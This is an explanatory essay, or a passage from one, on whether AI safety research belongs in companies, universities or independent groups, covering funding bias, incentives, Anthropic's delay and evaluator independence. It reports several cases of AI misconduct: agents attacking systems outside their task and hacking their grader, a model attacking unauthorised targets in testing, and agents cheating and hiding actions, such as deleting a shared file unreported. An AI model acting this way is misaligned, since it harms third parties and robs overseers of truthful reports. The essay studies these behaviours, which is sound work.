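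Company ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and uncommon in research on the dynamics of the platforms. Critics would expect this pattern if companies wanted to draw attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of their products. But ties were about as common as average in research on mental health, which could be at least as damaging to a social media company. The study could not show whether companies had caused the difference. Academics who run experiments on misinformation may just need companies' help more. The study also defined ties broadly, and the most common kind was past collaboration rather than money.

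### How far the tobacco comparison holds

*The Grey Hoodie Project* takes its name from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco company's secret scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954, as evidence spread that smoking caused lung cancer, US tobacco companies published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with those who protected public health and set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986, the body claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

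Much of the research that the tobacco industry funded was sound. But the people who chose the projects were usually lawyers, and they rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They favored studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. They also moved money from research on the health effects of tobacco to the basic science of cancer, which threatened sales less. The industry used basic research, the kind that markets are supposed to neglect, to avoid an applied question that mattered more to the public. A technology company's spending on basic research is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the company serves the public interest.

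Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in the ethics programmes and research partnerships that technology companies set up as their public image worsened in the late 2010s. They say they cannot prove that technology companies mean to influence academics. Lawsuits uncovered documents that revealed the tobacco companies' motives, but no similar collection exists for AI. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a death from smoking.

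The problem may be worse for AI than for tobacco in one respect, which is access to data. Scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but researchers who want to know how a chatbot affects its users often need records that only the company has. A company that shares data can also decide which questions researchers can use it to answer. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their co-authors describe a project in which Meta gives four research groups data on teenagers but does not let them ask for the specific posts the teenagers saw. The groups therefore could not have discovered, as Meta's own research had, that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

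### What medicine can and cannot show

Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Results favouring the product were 27% more common in the company-sponsored studies (a risk ratio of 1.27). For example, if 60 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 76 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would.

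| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

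Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The figure for harms is compatible with no difference.

On most standard measures of bias, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment. The advantage for sponsors must therefore come from something these measures don't cover. Companies may compare their drug with a weak alternative, publish only the successful trials or describe mixed results generously. They may also pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more good results without any bias. Cochrane nevertheless concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias.

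Later figures fit this pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of heavily cited trials funded only by companies, and in 80% of those funded by companies together with other funders.

In AI, as in medicine, a study can follow good methods and still give a sponsor the answer it wants, because the sponsor chose the question or decided whether to publish. This warning applies most directly when a company tests its own product, as in the Pymetrics audit. The 27% figure from medicine, however, can't be applied to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medical researchers can compare sponsored and independent trials because most trials declare their funding and many trials in the same area are alike. AI studies vary much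 more, and their authors may not declare company ties. In the social media research, 42% of the papers that declared no competing interests had company ties. A similar comparison in AI could easily put company-linked studies in the independent group and make the effect of sponsorship look smaller than it is.

The medical evidence also comes mainly from clinical trials, which are applied research. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how industry funding affects basic science. That evidence therefore offers little guidance on interpretability or learning theory, where a result rarely makes one company's product look better than another's.

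### Companies that warn about their own products

Tobacco companies denied that cigarettes were dangerous, whereas the leaders of AI companies often say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they pay researchers to study how. This counts against the idea that AI companies simply hide bad news.

Critics answer that warnings about AI can be good for business. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls it "safety-washing" when company leaders say that AI is extremely dangerous, present themselves as the responsible developers, and conclude that they must build it before someone worse does. Such warnings also signal to investors and customers that the product is powerful. The article appeared in Transformer, a publication whose main funder also supports many AI safety groups. Inside the companies, bad news about AI may still face more resistance than good news. A former OpenAI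 researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that the company's review of publications affected which projects people were willing to start.

This answer can become unfair if critics treat both denial and admission as signs of self-interest, because then nothing a company says about danger could count in its favour. Looking at which dangers companies discuss is more useful. Strauss and colleagues observe that company disclosures concentrate on malicious users and contain little about harm from ordinary, profitable use. When a company reports that criminals have misused its chatbot, most of the blame falls on the criminals. Publishing a finding that the chatbot makes its most loyal customers lonelier would be much stronger evidence that the company was willing to put the public first,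 because the finding would call the business itself into question.

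## The case that safety research belongs where the strongest models are built

Some employees of AI companies are among the people most worried about AI. Their main argument for doing safety research there is that certain dangers appear only in frontier models, and the companies have those models, the compute to experiment on them, records of how people use them, and the engineers who trained them. Academics may choose better questions than a company would, but without these resources they may have no way to answer them.

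Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks it would have made little sense to slow AI development in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them for such dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, especially alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Researchers probably could not have discovered this behaviour in a 2023 chatbot.

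Companies also see some problems before anyone else can. The Anthropic alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company's Claude models took during tests and internal use. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they can't watch a company's staff use its models. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can also use their unreleased models to help with safety research.

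The argument is weaker for research that doesn't need a frontier model. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be especially well suited to interpretability, because researchers can improve its techniques on smaller models. Researchers can also train a small model to be deceptive and study it, although they must then check whether the results hold for larger models. Working at a company also doesn't guarantee access to its best models. Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

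### How human feedback went from safety research to chatbots

Training from human feedback is probably the best example for this side of the dispute. It began as safety research, company laboratories developed it, and almost every chatbot developer now uses it or a method derived from it.

People often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do. If developers reward a system for a simple score, it may raise the score in a way nobody intended. University researchers were already training software from people's judgements in the 2000s. In 2017 a team including Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, and several DeepMind researchers made this work with modern neural networks. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could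 do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one.

The method depends on a second neural network, called the reward model, that learns to predict people's choices. It gives each clip or answer a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a person will prefer A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. They then train the main system to produce outputs that score highly. People have to judge only a small sample, because the reward model scores the rest.

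OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in much the same way, and rival companies soon adopted the method.

This history supports company research most strongly for the middle stage, when OpenAI made a promising idea work on GPT-3. That work was beyond most universities' means. The first experiments needed much less compute, since they used simulated robots and old Atari games. Academics also made important improvements once they could download capable models. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to do without the separate reward model, and Meta later used their method to train its Llama 3 models.

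Human feedback made chatbots much more pleasant to use, so it probably helped start the commercial race that Amodei now wants to slow. It also works less well when people can't tell whether an answer is right. One proposed solution is to have two AI systems argue before a human judge. Another is to have an AI system grade answers against written principles, which Anthropic has done since 2022. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put more effort into methods that were ready to use, like grading against principles, than into speculative ones like debate.

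### Three incentives and the work they leave out

Delaney and colleagues based that expectation on an analysis of what companies gain from safety research. They collected 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the largest group was on human feedback. Companies leave some research unpublished, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each of 11 kinds of safety research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table gives the clearest examples.

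| Incentive | Work it encourages | Work it does little for |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Human feedback; making models reliable in unusual situations | Safety among interacting AI systems; training deceptive models in order to study them |
| Regulation | Tests for dangerous abilities; interpretability | Stopping AI systems from seeking power; containing a model that may be working against its developer |
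| Usefulness | Human feedback; making models more honest | New kinds of AI with stronger safety guarantees; removing dangerous knowledge from models |

A company's reputation suffers most from failures that the public can see and trace to one product. Microsoft learned this in 2023, when its Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and threatened users. If two companies' AI agents cause an accident together, the public may not know which company to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it. Customers rarely notice interpretability research, but doing it well helps a company hire talented people.

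Lawmakers increasingly want proof that a model is safe, which gives companies a reason to develop tests but also to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues note that hiring outside testers only partly solves this problem, because a tester who wants more business may go easy on the client. Regulation can also discourage some research altogether, such as work on whether a company's own models deceive people, because the results could invite new rules or lawsuits. The incentive to develop tests also changes with politics. A 2023 US order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, one of the rules Delaney and colleagues cited, lasted only until January 2025.

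Usefulness is probably the most dependable of the three, because it brings in money whether or not the public or the government is watching. A model that makes up fewer facts is safer, and hospitals are more likely to buy it. But some safety measures make a product less useful. An AI agent that manages a supply chain has to make long plans and pursue them persistently, and researchers worry that these same tendencies could lead an agent to seek power. If a company suppressed them too strongly, customers might not want the agent.

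All three incentives are weak for research on entirely new designs. Someone might one day build an AI system with a mathematical proof that its risk stays below a set level, but the work could take many years, and the first such systems might be less capable than ordinary ones.

These are judgements from 2024, not measurements, and some of the incentives have since changed. Delaney and colleagues thought research on power-seeking would do little for a company's reputation while the danger seemed remote, but expected companies to take more interest if their models began to seek power. After the incidents of 2026, companies have much more reason to study AI agents that exceed their instructions.

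### What founders and staff want

Delaney and colleagues left personal values out of their analysis, though they noted that the founders of all three companies wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They doubted that values would predict which research a company would choose, and thought that profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

Amodei believes that values can spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few of them do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but his account is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. The effect also depends on Anthropic being a competitor of those companies, which a university safety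 centre is not.

Many employees seem to care about safety. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which amounts to admitting that good intentions inside a company may not be enough.

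Critics worry that good intentions can make a company less careful about its own motives. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety frees it to pursue its business interests aggressively. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Both criticisms could hold even if Amodei is sincere.

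### Do company researchers see the danger more clearly?

If working with frontier models helps people understand their dangers, company researchers should have different views from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found such a difference when they interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and build ever better successors. Seven interviewees worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits.

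Twenty of the 25 researchers called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said they and their colleagues discussed it regularly, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Academics described a culture of scepticism. A professor said people assume you don't know enough if you aren't criticising something, and a doctoral student said raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

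One former company researcher thought the difference came from experience, because people inside the companies had watched models improve year after year and had seen many arguments for an imminent slowdown prove wrong. But participants also said that believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, and the more sceptical ones added that companies have a reason to exaggerate progress to investors. If the believers already held their views when they arrived, those views are weak evidence of what people learn from access to the models. The four former employees disagreed about how clear the path was, which suggests that access alone doesn't settle the question, though four people is a very small sample.

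The sample has other problems. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven did not take part. People who thought the subject silly were probably less willing to spend up to an hour on it. The researchers found participants through papers on topics such as intelligence explosions, related workshops, personal contacts and recommendations, so the academics who took part had probably thought about the subject more than most professors have. The real gap between companies and universities may therefore be wider. Five of the nine academics were also doctoral students, so the study partly compares company scientists with people earlier in their careers.

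Later events have supported the company researchers. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. But METR's researchers did not work for Anthropic, which had let them examine internal data and interview staff. In this case, outsiders with good access could make the estimate.

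Outside researchers may find it harder to get access to the strongest models. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that could greatly speed up AI research for internal use, and four expected a public release. Companies would not want to help their rivals, and might get more value from their chips by using them for research than by serving customers. Outside researchers would then be studying weaker models than the ones that worried them most.

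### What Anthropic's delay cost

The companies' claim to put safety first is more convincing if they give something up for it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company wanted time to improve alignment and security, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

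*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time.

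The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much these measures would slow it. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The figures for waiting periods assume that developers keep observing them the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Amodei recommends writing the longer waiting period into law.

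| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all office work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

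Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, but even a week would be a small delay. The delay is probably small because the company's researchers continue their other work and find better methods while they wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They concluded that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

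These estimates measure how much later the danger arrives, not what Anthropic loses by delaying or what its staff achieve in the meantime. If 100 people worked on safety for those six weeks, they would do more than 11 person-years of work, which could easily be worth more than delaying the danger by two or three days.

How much the pause hurt Anthropic is harder to judge. Its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. New shares can jump for many reasons, but investors clearly weren't alarmed. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Steven Adler, a former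 OpenAI employee, had raised the general problem in September, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

Anthropic probably did make a real sacrifice by moving 100 skilled people away from building better models. But Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, and his company made this limited sacrifice when it was ahead.

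### Safety work that also sells

A critic can accept all this and still object that companies prefer safety work that helps their business. Even Anthropic's delay partly fits this pattern, because better security for a model's weights protects both the public from thieves who might misuse them and the company's most valuable property.

Safety research can be just as useful when the motive is commercial. Training models with human feedback spread through the industry within about a year of ChatGPT's release because it made products better, though no law required it. A safety method that made products worse would spread much more slowly, and perhaps only if governments required it. When solving a safety problem is also profitable, companies may well do the work faster than anyone else could.

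The objection is much stronger for research with no customer. Companies once left more room for it. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that researchers there could still pursue work with no obvious commercial use even as the business grew. He suspected this would be harder now.

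## The case for dividing the work among companies, universities and independent groups

If Hilton is right that companies now leave less room for research without a commercial use, others will have to do that research. Supporters of a third position want to divide safety research among companies, universities, non-profits and governments. They accept that companies are well placed to study the newest models but don't want companies to set the whole field's priorities.

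### Spreading the bets

Nobody knows which safety methods will work on AI systems much more capable than today's. Investors facing this kind of uncertainty buy a mix of assets so that one piece of bad news can't ruin all of their investments. Society should likewise pursue several approaches to safety that would fail for different reasons.

Companies already have good reasons to pay for work on human feedback, so an extra million dollars from a charity would change little there. The charity could do more good by backing approaches that companies will not pursue. Delaney and colleagues warned in 2024 that the safety research which companies have least reason to do might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported it.

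A hypothetical example shows why the mix matters. Suppose several safety methods all depend on people being able to recognise a bad answer, and there is a 50% chance that people will still be able to do this with future systems. If they can, each method independently has a 60% chance of working. If they can't, all the methods fail. A funder who already supports two of these methods can afford one more project.

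| Methods funded | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Two that share the assumption | 42% |
| Three that share the assumption | 47% |
| Two that share it, plus an unrelated method with a 15% chance | 51% |

The third method of the first kind is twice as likely to work as the unrelated method (30% versus 15%), but it adds only about half as much to the overall chance of success. In this example, the funder should prefer the unrelated method if its chance of working is above about 8%.

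Real funders can't calculate these chances, and researchers sometimes neglect an approach because it is bad. Outsiders may also pay for work that a company has already done privately. A funder who spreads a small budget over many projects may leave each with too little money to succeed.

### What each sector does best

Universities have a good claim to interpretability research on small models, but even this is open to dispute. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an older online debate among supporters of the effective altruism movement, one participant argued that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another replied that universities had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating which inputs most affected a model's answer.

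The two participants eventually agreed to decide case by case where each project would best be done. One of them also warned donors that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety might spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and call that work AI safety. The same participant thought funding a particular professor's project would be safer, because the donor could compare it with projects elsewhere.

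Governments can test models before companies release them, and they don't need to win the companies' business. The best-known government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's test of an OpenAI model before its public release. Staff gave the model a simulated cybersecurity exercise, turned off the filters that normally block attacks, and checked whether it attacked unauthorised targets. The model attacked them more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Most academics could not have run this test at the time because they didn't have the model.

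Government testing has its own dangers. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. The AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for outside testers to certify that a system is safe. It values outside tests because they check companies' claims and let someone without a conflict of interest choose which risks to examine.

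### The non-profits

Some researchers want more resources than a university offers and fewer commercial limits than a company imposes. Many of them have gone to small non-profits. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, is one of the most prominent. It began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

Apollo Research, which Transformer also lists as a non-profit, is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developers would reject. It now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose well before the model reached the final version that outside testers usually receive.

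FAR.AI has shown how much researchers can learn without a frontier model. In work published in 2023, its researchers and several academics trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was not a strong Go player in general. The result showed that a very capable system can still have a serious weakness.

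These groups need trained people, many of whom come from MATS, a programme that matches new researchers with experienced mentors. According to Transformer, applications to MATS grew about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate fell nearly to Harvard's.

Money limits what outside testers can do. One tester told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a responsible test of whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws would require his team to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. The Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders.

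Even well-funded testers lack settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and calls evaluation groups harmful because they take the burden of proof away from companies. On this view, a company should have to show that its model is safe before anyone else has to show that it is dangerous. This is a good objection to using outside tests instead of rules, but regulators would need people who can run such tests either way.

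### Comparing how often AI agents cheat

Outsiders are especially useful for comparing companies, since no company wants to publish a ranking in which it comes last. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of comparisons covering 17 safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. Gray Swan ran 20 models repeatedly through 25 scenarios like this one and averaged each model's cheating rate across them. The table shows some of the results.

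| Model | Developer | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But no single scenario could explain the gap between those models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models also vary enough that a company's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

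Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it ranks. It sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, whose models took the first four places, in 2024. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores, and Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of the tracker's tests, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Gray Swan publishes detailed results but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its work harder for others to check.

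A second tester can help with that problem. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its own tests of what models can do. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives cheating rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the institute's cybersecurity tests. These were older models on different tasks, so the figures don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they show why it would be unwise to rely on one test to judge which company's agents are the most honest.

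### Who pays the independent groups

US government agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so most independent groups depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. The most prominent donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer. From January 2024 to the time of Transformer's article, it gave more than $205 million to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the risks of very powerful AI. This spending gives one donor a lot of influence over a small field.

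This dependence weakens the portfolio argument. If most independent groups need the approval of donors who think alike, their projects may rest on the same assumptions and fail together. Mechanistic interpretability may be an example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed that interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. University researchers who study language complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. Even if Hendrycks is wrong about the science, donors who follow a company's enthusiasm are not diversifying the research they fund.

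The groups also share staff with the companies they examine. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training with human feedback at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Few people would call an environmental group independent if investors in oil companies funded it and former oil company employees ran it.

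Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. In the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups, calls on AI companies to let several outside organisations with differing views work inside them. It also says the companies should not own or govern these organisations, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.

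*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found large gaps in the forum's earlier and more detailed standard. The standard's checklist covers evaluators who work for the company during the test, but not those who recently left it or hope to join it. One person who worked on METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years.

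The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a rival company's stake in them, but does not expressly forbid the rival from controlling them. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the METR case came from METR's own disclosures. Some staff will probably always move between the companies and evaluators, because few outsiders know how the companies train frontier models. But evaluators could easily disclose their staff's past jobs and current job talks, and remove from the assessment anyone who is negotiating with the company.

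### Peer review and its costs

Many independent researchers publish first on their own websites or on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Some never send the work to a journal or conference. They told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write academic papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

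Outside review matters most when researchers expect a particular result. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on scheming with ape-language studies from 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper notes that a small, overlapping group has made most of the claims that AI models scheme, and that many in the group already believed very powerful AI was close.

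Researchers had reasons for leaving the academic system, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models in it may be out of date. Reviewers are unpaid, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that a leading machine learning conference condemned the practice. Academics also need to publish steadily, which critics in the effective altruism debate said pushes them towards small problems they can solve quickly with existing models instead of harder questions that may take years. The researcher whose post started the debate replied that safety research had too few concrete problems, and that writing papers forces people to define them.

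Publication is slow, so it makes sense for a group to post results before review. But slowness is a poor reason to skip review, since the group can submit its paper to a conference on the same day it puts the paper online.

### What experts think of company science

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts, about 71% of them in academia, and interviewed 17 to find out why so little work on AI safety and ethics collects data from people, for example through interviews or experiments. Respondents in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it. They named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a typical computing paper cost under $1,000. Another had lost a grant and abandoned a study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost about $300,000.

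Several interviewees doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. A manager at a non-profit said that companies have a business reason to make their models look robust, and thought it "very problematic" that people trust the companies because they employ the best scientists. Two interviewees mentioned a 2014 experiment in which Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw, without asking them, to study their emotions. But Bo and colleagues also stress how much companies could contribute through their skilled staff and their data on real users.

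These interviews are weak evidence about how good company research is. Of the 17 interviewees, 14 were academics, two worked for non-profits and only one worked in industry, though that person also worried about commercial influence. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and they acknowledge that people who already favoured human studies were more likely to volunteer. The survey also shows that companies are only part of the problem. Technical researchers valued human studies less than social scientists did, and some students said their academic supervisors discouraged them from doing any.

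Companies and non-profits often lack the formal ethics review that universities require before research on people. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could arrange for academics to study companies' user data under independent ethical oversight. The non-profit manager had already found a simpler way to divide the work, by paying for fellowships so that university students could do the human studies the organisation could not.

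## Do companies neglect safety research?

People who accuse companies of neglecting safety research may mean that companies do too little of it, that their safety work has little influence, or that they study the wrong dangers. Published papers suggest that the leading companies devote about as large a share of their research to safety as top universities do, and that company safety papers get far more attention. The companies' choice of topics is easier to criticise, although universities have many of the same gaps.

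### How much safety research companies publish

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). The researchers searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias", then used a language model to decide which of the matching papers were really about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, on subjects from alignment and interpretability to privacy, discrimination and regulation. The table uses fractional authorship.

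| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Safety's share of papers | 16% | 12% |
| Citations to all generative AI papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Papers on high-risk uses and harms | 67 | 217 |
| High-risk share of papers | 4% | 6% |

The universities published more safety papers in total, but safety made up a slightly larger share of the companies' output. The reported company share is 16%, though the company counts work out closer to 17%. Counting each paper in full gives about 18% for the companies and 13% for the universities, so the gap doesn't come from how Strauss and colleagues divided the credit.

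This could come from gaps in the data. Papers were not collected from Meta's website, which probably explains why the sample has only 64 Meta papers. If the missing papers were mostly about making models more capable, including them would lower the share of company research that is about safety. The sample includes research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, which may raise that share, but it leaves out system cards, the long documents in which companies describe a new model's risks and test results. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI's system cards now contain much of its public safety work.

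The language model may also have mislabelled some papers, especially the 92 without abstracts. Given these uncertainties, a gap of four percentage points is too small to be reliable. The safest conclusion is that both groups gave safety a similar share of their papers, which is still evidence against the idea that these five companies neglected it compared with universities.

Safety's share of papers doesn't measure its share of effort, though. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of all staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at the company with the smallest share. These figures are compatible with the 16% share of papers, because the companies also employ salespeople, lawyers and many engineers who never write papers.

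### Safety papers at the main conferences

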